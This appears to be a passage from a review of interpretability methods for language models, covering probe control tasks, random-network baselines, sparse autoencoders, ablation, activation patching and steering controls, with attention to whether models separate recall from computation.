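The larger neural network gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real labels but 21.6 points on the random ones, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout, a common way to limit a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and units during training, did not reliably help.

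In a contrast panel, the control task should assign random labels by something that recurs across prompts, such as topic. Random labels for individual prompts would be a poor control because the held-out prompts are new, so labels memorized in training don't help. Nabi's probe fell to chance on such labels, as expected. A researcher could instead give geometry, fractions, rivers and films a random label each, and measure how well the probe learns those labels.

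*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to position in a text. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning succeed when the researchers patch them into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. In one control, all the states at a position get the same random label. In another, the researchers shuffle the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves that position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the second control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and it was higher for all 50 probes, so position alone can't explain their success.

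The second control would work well for a panel whose categories differ somewhat in length. Shuffling the labels only among prompts of similar length keeps any relation between length and category. If the probe does better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it uses something besides length.

Researchers have criticised control tasks on several grounds. A control task gives each word one fixed label, even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this may make the task trivial and unlike natural language, since the best strategy is to memorise the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other evidence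 suggested the opposite. Selectivity also depends on settings such as the probe's number of hidden units. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the hidden states, and reports that this measure doesn't require tuning those settings.

On a contrast panel, a probe can be highly selective without detecting any computation. A probe that could read only digits would separate sums from trivia almost perfectly and do badly on random labels for topics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property, which is too strong an inference for a panel.

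### Dead salmons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted what the photographs showed. The researchers had tested each place separately without correcting for the number of tests. Picking the best of 28 layers without such a correction is the same mistake.

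*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has similar false discoveries, and uses networks with random weights, rather than random labels, as the baseline for probes. The researchers extended their experiment on film reviews to 1,000 sentences and compared linear probes on the trained BERT with probes on 20 randomly reinitialized copies. Each probe took the average of a sentence's hidden states as input.

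Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer was significantly better than the random copies, although the gap widened in the later layers. The test was not very sensitive, because a layer had to beat all 20 random copies to be significant at the usual threshold, as with the 20 random vectors in the steering test by Sahoo and colleagues.

When the researchers probed for parts of speech on 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. They also probed Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For the random version, they randomised the model's layers but kept its trained token vectors. These vectors already contained some information about location, yet the trained model's final layers still clearly outperformed the random ones. The comparison with random networks is therefore useful because it removes some findings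 and keeps others.

The analogy with the salmon is misleading because the salmon result was luck and the random BERT result probably was not. A second scan of the salmon would probably have shown something else, whereas the probe on random BERT was accurate on held-out sentences. Reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative, and the average of a sentence's hidden states depends on its words even if the weights are random. The separation is therefore real, although training did not produce it. A correction for multiple tests would have removed the salmon result but not the BERT result.

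Randomising can also fail to create a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the hidden states as another way to create one. Rotating all the hidden states together leaves their distances and angles unchanged, so a linear probe would separate them just as well. This test only makes sense for a method that interprets individual neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

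A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features, chosen from a list of many thousands:

$$h \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. To check, they have a language model describe a feature from the texts that activate it most, then test whether a second language model call can predict from the description where the feature is active.

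Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared several versions of each model:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | All weights, or all except the token vectors, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
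| Step 0 | The weights as they were before training |
| Noise control | Each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, but the other weights are the trained ones |

One hundred features from each autoencoder were scored by AUROC. At 6.9 billion parameters, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Among the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones.

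The noise control helps to explain why. In a random network, "small" has the same input vector every time, and the random layers transform it in much the same way, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. In the noise control, "small" has a different vector at each occurrence, so the autoencoder has no consistent pattern to find. Heap and colleagues show examples of features from random networks that respond to a single word, such as "small" or "tasks", or to part of one, such as the "Stark" in "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". These features score well because they are easy to describe and predict.

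The trained and random networks did differ in the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens. This entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to only one token and rises as the activity spreads over more. It rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted a description well. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found something in trained models, not that they find nothing there.

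Later results are mixed. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B, and the trained model did significantly better on most tests that use known labels. But the random model scored higher on one of these tests, which changes features to disturb particular probes. *SAEBench* warns that such comparisons can mislead because probes on a random network are less accurate to begin with. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores on a random GPT-2. But the features did not recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different starting values, so repeating the training may be a useful check.

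Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. On Gemma-2-2B, their constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. For editing facts, such as the country a city is in, the constrained autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

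These near-ties come from a version in which each feature's direction starts at random and can move, as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. This leaves considerable freedom, because a vector of length 1 at that limit still has a component of 0.6 in a learned direction perpendicular to the starting one. When the directions could not move, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary autoencoder. The results show that the scores are too lenient, but not that learning the directions is useless.

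Fully random directions did match the ordinary autoencoder on a test closer to a contrast panel, in which the researchers picked the single feature that best identified a concept. At one setting, both reached an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with any concept by chance. Testing on held-out prompts wouldn't reveal these chance matches, because a random direction that happens to separate arithmetic prompts from trivia prompts will also separate new ones.

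### What separation in an untrained network proves

If an untrained network separates sums from trivia, the separation does not require training. The trained model may still process the two kinds of prompt differently. It might separate them by what it computes, even if an untrained network reaches the same AUROC using the digits in the prompts.

Hewitt and Liang found such a difference despite nearly equal scores when they compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network run on ELMo's word vectors. Linear probes labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo, but selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. Word identity was harder to read from ELMo's hidden states, so the probe must have relied more on something else that ELMo had learned. The similar accuracies therefore don't show that ELMo's layer had learned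 nothing about grammar.

Comparing trained and untrained networks on an ordinary panel is unlikely to reveal much, because both may be close to an AUROC of 1.0. A better test needs prompts on which surface cues fail, such as the crossed design in which a probe fitted on mathematical topics has to separate recall from computation on everyday ones, like counting the days of the week. The following AUROC values are invented:

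| Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sums against trivia | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Recall against computation, on a new topic | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The first row provides almost no evidence about training. In the second row, the untrained network is near chance because nothing in its weights connects subtracting numbers with counting days, so the trained network's advantage must come from something it learned.

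The untrained networks should have the same architecture as the trained model and weights of a similar size, and at least 99 are needed to reach a p-value of 0.01. Networks that keep the trained token vectors but have random layers help to locate the effect. If the probe does as well on these as on the trained model, the later layers add nothing that it can use. A researcher can also test versions of the model saved during training. If the separation on new topics appears only when the model starts to get sums right, it is more likely to be related to calculation.

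Even then, the trained model may have learned something other than the process in question. It could have learned from its training text that "how many" and "in five days" tend to occur in similar questions, and a probe could use that similarity even if the model did no calculation.

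## From separation to a causal role

A method can sort new prompts, pass a crossed design, beat an untrained network and still measure something that has no effect on the model's answers. To find out whether the model uses what the method measured, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and record the effect on its behaviour. They can remove a component's contribution (ablation), replace it with the contribution from another prompt (activation patching), or add a direction to the hidden states (steering).

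### How a property can be readable but unused

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and both are 1 for sums and 0 for trivia questions. If the later layers use only the first number, a probe that reads the second still separates the categories perfectly. A small change $\Delta h$ in the hidden state changes the score of an answer by about

$$\Delta\,\text{score} \approx g^{\top} \Delta h$$

where the gradient $g$ measures how sensitive the score is to each number. Here $g$ might be (3, 0), so raising the first number by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score and raising the second adds nothing. A probe depends on how the hidden states differ between prompts, the answer depends on $g$, and nothing in training forces the two to agree.

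A transformer's hidden state is likely to contain unused information because each layer adds to the vector it receives. For example, a trace of the digits in a prompt can remain there long after the last layer that uses it.

Even a very selective component may be a poor means of controlling behaviour. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for single MLP neurons that respond to one concept, such as Paris. Forcing one of the most selective neurons to a fixed value made the model's text worse without introducing the concept. Adding a direction built from whole hidden states did introduce it, for example by turning a neutral story toward the Eiffel Tower.

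### Ablation and its controls

In an ablation, researchers choose components using one set of prompts, overwrite those components' output, and measure how far accuracy falls on other prompts. They can replace the output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a different prompt. If a neuron's activation is usually near 10, at 9 for trivia and 11 for sums, setting it to zero creates a state that never occurs when the model runs normally. Setting it to 10 removes only the difference between the categories. Hanna and colleagues consider averages less harmful than zeros but still risky, and prefer values from another prompt because the model does produce them.

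A fall in accuracy means little without comparisons, since deleting enough of any network will break it:

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same number of random components | Any damage of this size lowers accuracy |
| The least active components | Ranking by activity doesn't pick out what matters |
| Components with equally large outputs | Large values matter for every task |
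| Accuracy on the other category | The model has become worse at everything |

### Localizers in language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the localizer method from brain research to language models. They selected the neurons whose activity differed most significantly between sentences and lists of nonwords. These neurons predicted brain data better than randomly chosen neurons did, and setting them to zero impaired the models on language tasks.

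Hanna and colleagues doubt that this reveals a language network. Some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and merely storing those values less precisely can ruin a model. If the localizer selected such neurons, zeroing them would hurt language along with everything else. Random neurons are a weak control because a random sample contains few of these outliers. But a significance test divides each difference by its variability, so large values alone wouldn't get a neuron selected. Ablating other neurons with equally large values would show whether the size of the values explains the damage.

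AlKhamissi and colleagues also had preliminary results for mathematics and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. Jamaa and colleagues tested these results on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion weights. One localizer compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and the other compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs.

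For each localizer, Jamaa and colleagues ranked the numbers that the layers output, then zeroed the most active 1%, the least active 1% or one of 15 random selections of 1%. The models then answered multiple-choice questions from three theory-of-mind tests and three tests of mathematical or visual reasoning.

Removing the most active units did not lower performance significantly more than the controls did. On MATH, a set of competition problems, removing the least active units lowered performance significantly more than removing either the most active units or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units from the arithmetic contrast lowered performance more than removing the units from the false-belief stories.

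Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their stimuli were too narrow, because the arithmetic contrast contained only addition and subtraction. They propose adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. Narrow stimuli could explain why the selected units mattered no more than random ones for MATH, which also covers algebra and geometry. This failure is hard to notice because the fixed cutoff always selects the most active 1% of units, even if no unit is related to the task.

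But narrow stimuli don't explain why zeroing the least active units did more damage than zeroing random ones. Hidden states contain negative numbers, and if "least active" meant the most negative numbers instead of those closest to zero, this control removed some strongly active units. Jamaa and colleagues also wonder whether the output of whole layers is too coarse a level to analyze. This concern seems at least as important, because zeroing a number in a layer's output also erases everything that earlier layers added to it.

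Removing the units found by the arithmetic contrast didn't hurt performance on MATH more than removing random units did. This counts against another possible explanation for the damage to theory of mind, which is that the contrast may have found units that models need for any hard question. The idea comes from the brain, where the system that responds to hard arithmetic also responds to many other difficult tasks.

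### A double dissociation with 60 questions

The abstract of *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* claims the double dissociation that a contrast between mathematics and facts would need. It reports a drop of up to 15% on facts in Qwen and Llama models, and a comparable drop on multi-step inference.

At least one version of the paper weakens this claim. It tests only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its limitations section says that technical constraints limited the causal tests, and its conclusion calls the ablations inconclusive. The abstract mentions linguistics puzzles, but the dataset consists of 30 recall and 30 reasoning questions about geography.

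Even at face value, a 15% drop on 30 questions is only four or five answers. If changes in either direction were equally likely, five changed answers would all go from right to wrong 1 time in 32. That probability doesn't account for the search through many layers and heads that selected the components. Thirty questions are also too few to show that the other ability is intact. An ablation that causes errors on one reasoning question in 20 would leave all 30 answers unchanged about a fifth of the time.

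The questions are another problem. A typical recall question is "What is the capital of France?" A typical reasoning question states that France is in Europe and that Paris is the capital of France, then asks which continent Paris is in. The reasoning question has 17 words, while the recall question has 6. It also contains the answer, so a model could copy "Europe" from it.

Differences in prompt length may explain why so much of the model seemed specialised. The study classed 583 of 784 attention heads (about three quarters) and 31% of the 530,432 MLP neurons as specific to a task. When that many heads respond differently to two kinds of prompt, length is a more likely reason than specialisation. The 50 most task-specific neurons all kept their preference in five subsets of the data, but the study had picked them from the same data.

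### Activation patching and its controls

Ablation can show that a component matters, but patching is better for finding out what it contributes. To test whether an attention head carries the instruction to add, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?" and store the head's output.
2. Run it on "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?" and insert the stored output.
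3. Measure whether the answer moves from 2:00 toward 8:00.

If it does, the head may carry addition, the answer 8:00 or general information about the first prompt. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) therefore adds four controls. The first inserts output from a prompt with the same operation but different wording or content. If that moves the scores as much, the effect isn't specific to the operation. The second uses a prompt that has the same answer but needs a different operation. The third inserts a random change of equal size, and the fourth reinserts the target prompt's own output, which should change nothing.

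Quirke applied these tests to attention heads in three models with seven to eight billion weights. There were five kinds of computation (arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times), with factual questions such as capitals as a control. Each kind had 25 prompts. For every head $h$, Quirke measured the drop $\Delta$ in the log probability of the right answer after zeroing the head, and calculated

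$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

The score is high only if removing the head hurts performance on one kind of prompt much more than on any other. The next table gives the drops after zeroing the five heads selected for arithmetic or for facts. A drop of 0.166 means the probability of the right answer fell by about 15%.

| Model | Heads selected for | Drop on that kind | Largest drop on another kind |
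|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Arithmetic | 0.166 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B | Facts | 0.271 | −0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | 0.364 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Facts | 0.403 | 0.282 |
| Mistral-7B | Arithmetic | 0.951 | 0.953 |
| Mistral-7B | Facts | 0.288 | −0.028 |

In Llama, removing the arithmetic heads left factual recall almost unaffected, and removing the fact heads did not affect arithmetic. This is the crossover needed from a panel of sums and trivia, though the effects are small. In Mistral, removing the arithmetic heads hurt another kind of prompt just as much as arithmetic, and the effect of removing Qwen's fact heads was not very specific either. Removing Qwen's arithmetic heads did not have a specific effect in a larger test with 120 sums, although these heads look selective in the table. In that test, ablation eliminated about 9% of the exact answers to sums and up to 10%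 on other kinds of prompt, mostly clock times.

### Necessary, readable and repairable, but not transferable

A head for Qwen's clock-time problems passed every test except the last. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these problems and by at most 0.486 on other prompts. A simple classifier could identify the type of task from the heads' output. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head, while restoring it only at the answer tokens repaired 6%, so the head seems to matter while the model reads the question.

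Quirke's patching experiment did not support the conclusion many researchers would now draw, that this head determines which operation the model performs. Moving the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But output from a prompt with the same operation raised the corresponding score by 1.338, so the effect was not specific to addition. The scores of implausible answers and answers in the wrong format rose along with those of the right ones.

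Eight heads or sets of heads in the study's main comparison mattered mostly while the model read the prompt. None of them transferred the computation once Quirke applied the controls. The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation and included no transfers between facts and arithmetic.

A failed transfer doesn't prove that the model has no movable instruction to add. Quirke checked the method on a direction that earlier research had found to carry a task. Applying that direction to a prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Quirke also trained three tiny models to add and subtract, and the method could override the stated operation in the one model that had formed a compact state to carry it. The test can therefore detect some movable states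 but may miss others, especially where several components carry the operation together.

Transfer is also too strict a requirement for some roles. A head that brings the number 7 from the prompt to the last token is needed to compute a sum, but its output contains no operation to transfer. Failing the transfer test is evidence that a head doesn't select the computation, but the head may still take part in it.

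### Steering and its controls

Steering strength is hard to compare between models, layers or directions because hidden states differ in length. Wu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction $c$ of that length:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat{d}$$

where $\hat{d}$ has length 1. With $c = 0.2$ and a hidden state of length 50, the added vector has length 10. In their tests of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, an unscaled difference vector amounted to anything from 12% to 27% of the hidden state's length. Larger models seemed easier to steer when the researchers used one raw strength, one layer and the probability of a single token. The trend was no longer significant after they scaled the vectors and chose the settings on separate concepts, although the data did not rule out a moderate increase.

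They also required three results before counting a concept as steerable. Adding the Paris direction had to raise the probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words, adding the Tokyo direction had to do the reverse, and adding random directions had to do neither. The effect peaked at a low or middling steering strength, then fell as the steering began to spoil the text.

A random direction needs the same search over layers and strengths as the real one. If researchers try 40 combinations of layer and strength for the real direction and only one for the random direction, the real direction has 40 chances to produce a strong result by luck.

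Wu and colleagues could check a specific prediction, that a Paris direction should produce words about Paris. It's less obvious what a "computation" direction should produce. More correct sums might be a sign that it works but, as with Hong and colleagues' reasoning direction, the improvement could also come from shorter or tidier answers.

### How much do the circuits overlap?

Researchers can also find the circuit for each task and compare the circuits. Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits, $A$ and $B$, as the number of connections they share divided by the number that belong to either:

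$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B| - |A \cap B|}$$

Across all pairs of tasks in the study, the median overlap between circuits was 0.11. Two circuits with 100 connections each have this overlap if they share 20 of their 180 distinct connections. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, but few other pairs came close.

Simple sums in Llama-3-8B did not overlap much with any other task, including recalling capitals. The overlap was low even with a task about which year can follow another, which also involves numbers. If low overlap is normal, the low overlap between sums and capitals is only weak evidence that arithmetic and recall are separate.

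Every circuit included all of the model's MLPs, and most of the connections shared by all the circuits ran between MLPs. Removing the shared part cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Counting shared connections treats a vital connection and a marginal one alike, so Hanna and colleagues also ran each task using another task's circuit. They measured the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovered:

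$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Here $m$ is the full model's score, $m_C$ the score with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ the score when every component receives values from a different prompt. With scores of 5, 4.4 and 1, the circuit recovers 85%, the level that Hanna and colleagues required for a circuit on its own task.

Circuits for tasks that needed reasoning or knowledge recovered a median of 14% on one another's tasks, and circuits for linguistic form recovered 11%. When circuits were tested on the other group's tasks, the medians were 1% and 5%. The groups differ, but even within a group one circuit is a poor substitute for another. The two capital tasks also clustered together, apart from the reasoning tasks, which is modest evidence that recall differs from the rest.

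### Stronger evidence from many tasks

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer division using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each MLP neuron $i$, Han and colleagues estimated the effect of swapping its value between the two prompts:

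$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

The first factor is the difference in the neuron's activity, and the second is the sensitivity of the answer score $\mathcal{L}$ to that activity. If the activity differs by 1.5 and the sensitivity is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.6. A neuron whose activity differs greatly but has no influence on the answer has an estimated effect of 0.

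The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their values with those from the alternative prompts and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains. For neurons from formal reasoning tasks, the drops were 32.0% and 3.0%. GPT-2, an old model that fails the reasoning tasks, separated only language from everything else, so the wording of the prompts is unlikely to have created the finer divisions.

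These results seem to contradict those of Jamaa and colleagues, who found no specific damage from zeroing units selected with arithmetic. A more likely reason than zeroing is that Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, while Jamaa and colleagues selected units by activity. Zeroing can't fully explain the difference, because Han and colleagues got similar results when they set neurons to zero. The studies also examined different parts of the model.

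Han and colleagues did not include factual recall as a domain, so their results don't separate it from arithmetic. The type of answer may also have affected their results. Many of the formal tasks end in a number, and neurons that promote number tokens would matter for all of those tasks. Questions such as "In what year did the Titanic sink?" would help test this, because they require a stored fact but have a numerical answer.

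### Which interventions would support two regimes?

A good test of two regimes would select components on one task and try them on different tasks that should need the same process. The components for additions in digits, for example, should also matter for sums in words and for counting days of the week. The components for capitals should matter for authors and for the year the Titanic sank. The following drops in accuracy, in percentage points, are invented:

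| Components removed | New computation tasks | New recall tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Selected on additions in digits | 40 | 3 |
| Selected on capitals | 2 | 35 |
| Random, with equally large outputs | 2 | 2 |

With a few hundred questions per cell, this pattern would be hard to explain by digits, difficulty or general damage. But like any double dissociation, it would not prove that the two processes occupy separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites Plaut and Shallice (1993), who damaged a small network to varying degrees and found crossed deficits even though the network had no separate modules.

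The ablations would show that the model depends on different components for the two kinds of task. To call these regimes, researchers would also have to show that the model can answer the same prompt either by recall or by calculation. They could test this with a familiar puzzle whose numbers have been changed. In the original, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. If the total is changed to $1.30, a model that recalls the old answer gives 5 cents, while a model that calculates gives 15 cents.

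If a direction derived from sums and trivia reflects computation, adding it should move the model toward 15 cents and subtracting it should move the model toward 5 cents. Random directions of the same length should do neither. Researchers could then raise the strength in small steps and plot the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. A steady rise would suggest that recall and calculation both contribute to the answer in varying amounts. If the ratio barely moved and then jumped at a similar strength for many puzzles, the model would be behaving as though it had two regimes.
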